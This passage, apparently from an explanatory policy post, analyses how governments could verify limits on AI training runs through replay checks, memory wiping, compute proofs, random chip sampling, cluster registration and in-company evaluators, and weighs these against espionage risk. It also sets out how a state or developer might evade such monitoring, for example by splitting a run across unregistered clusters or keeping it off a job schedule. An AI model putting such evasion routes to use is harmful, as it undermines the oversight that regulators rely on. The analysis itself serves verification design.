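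A real training run might send very little data out of its servers, so Plan A combines replay with limits on how much data each rack of chips can send or receive, and with regular wiping of the chips' memory so that a partly trained model can't build up there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists stricter measures, such as wiping memory every few minutes or making chips prove that more than 95% of their computation went to approved work. Any one of the measures it lists would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms.

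The 95% rule weakens as the fleet grows. The remaining 5% of Google's operating chips at the end of 2025 would be about 170,000 H100e, the capacity of five reference runs, though the other restrictions would make those chips hard to use for training. The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to work around the stricter measures, unless AI greatly speeds up their research.

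The techniques are still at an early stage. In a first test by the company Amodo Design, an attempt to provably wipe a rack's memory took about 24 hours and seems to have left a large part of it unwiped. Replay also does not show what the declared program does, because a training program reproduces its output just as an inference program does. Plan A addresses this with a list of approved programs and models.

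If the monitor supplies the replay servers, they could leak users' data and the company's methods. If the company supplies them, the monitor can check only outward facts, such as how much data went in and how much computation each answer took. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, could avoid both problems. They currently take about a million times as much computing as the original work, and researchers disagree about whether sampling would make them practical.

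### Other ways to keep pace

Governments could keep the number of checks constant by setting the limit on training runs as a share of world capacity. If the banned run always uses at least 0.16% of that capacity, 1,900 checks will catch it 95% of the time however many chips there are. But the limit would rise to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP within three years, and smaller runs would be lawful.

They could also require owners to register small clusters, to stop an evader from splitting a run across clusters that nobody has to declare. If the registration limit were 1,000 H100e, an evader would need at least 32 unregistered clusters to carry out the reference run in 90 days. At 100 H100e, it would need more than 320, each with its own building, power supply and staff. The register would also become much larger. Baker and colleagues left small clusters out of their scheme because monitoring them would intrude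 on ordinary computing and require more precise methods. Chip progress makes the intrusion worse, because a limit fixed in H100e would cover smaller and smaller machine rooms. Already, 1,000 H100e is only about 400 B200s.

Another possibility is to station third-party evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

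An evaluator who can read a company's job schedule and question its engineers doesn't have to sample chips. Because the number of leading developers grows far more slowly than the number of chips, the evaluators' workload would grow mainly with the number of large jobs at each company. But evaluators see only what the company shows them, and a company that wanted to hide a run would keep it off the schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so an evaluator at either company wouldn't see what the cloud provider's other customers run. Both commitments are voluntary, and a developer with something to hide could decline to make one.

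### What more checks reveal

All of these methods show the monitor more than whether someone broke the rules. Daley argues that this is the main obstacle to agreement, because the access that reassures one state also exposes the other. A monitor checking training runs might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research. Better analysis increases the exposure, since the monitor can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and can re-examine stored records later with better tools.

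If inspectors can see what each chip was doing, 1,900 random checks would also let them estimate the share of the fleet used for training to within about 2 percentage points. The 33,000 checks needed three years later would narrow that margin to about half a point. A monitor that keeps its chance of catching the same banned run constant would therefore learn more about lawful activity every year.

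Daley expects a state that fears such inferences to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He wants monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so the inspected state can see exactly what the monitor collected and kept. A check that returned only "pass" or "fail" would prevent most of the survey effect. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI data centers against a determined state.

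He also stresses timing, because discovering a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. A rate of checking that has a 95% chance of catching the reference run over 90 days has about a 63% chance of catching it in its first 30 days. Raising the 30-day chance to 95% would take three times as many checks, or about 5,600 every 90 days.

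At today's stock, about 430 checks would give an even chance of catching the reference run, 1,900 would give 95%, and 2,900 would give 99%. The formula doesn't determine which of these standards to adopt. Daley argues that governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk they can tolerate, as they did in the 1963 dispute over inspections. An even chance of exposure might deter a state that had little to gain from cheating. But a state that believed one successful run could give its rival a lasting lead might reject even a 1% chance of missing it.
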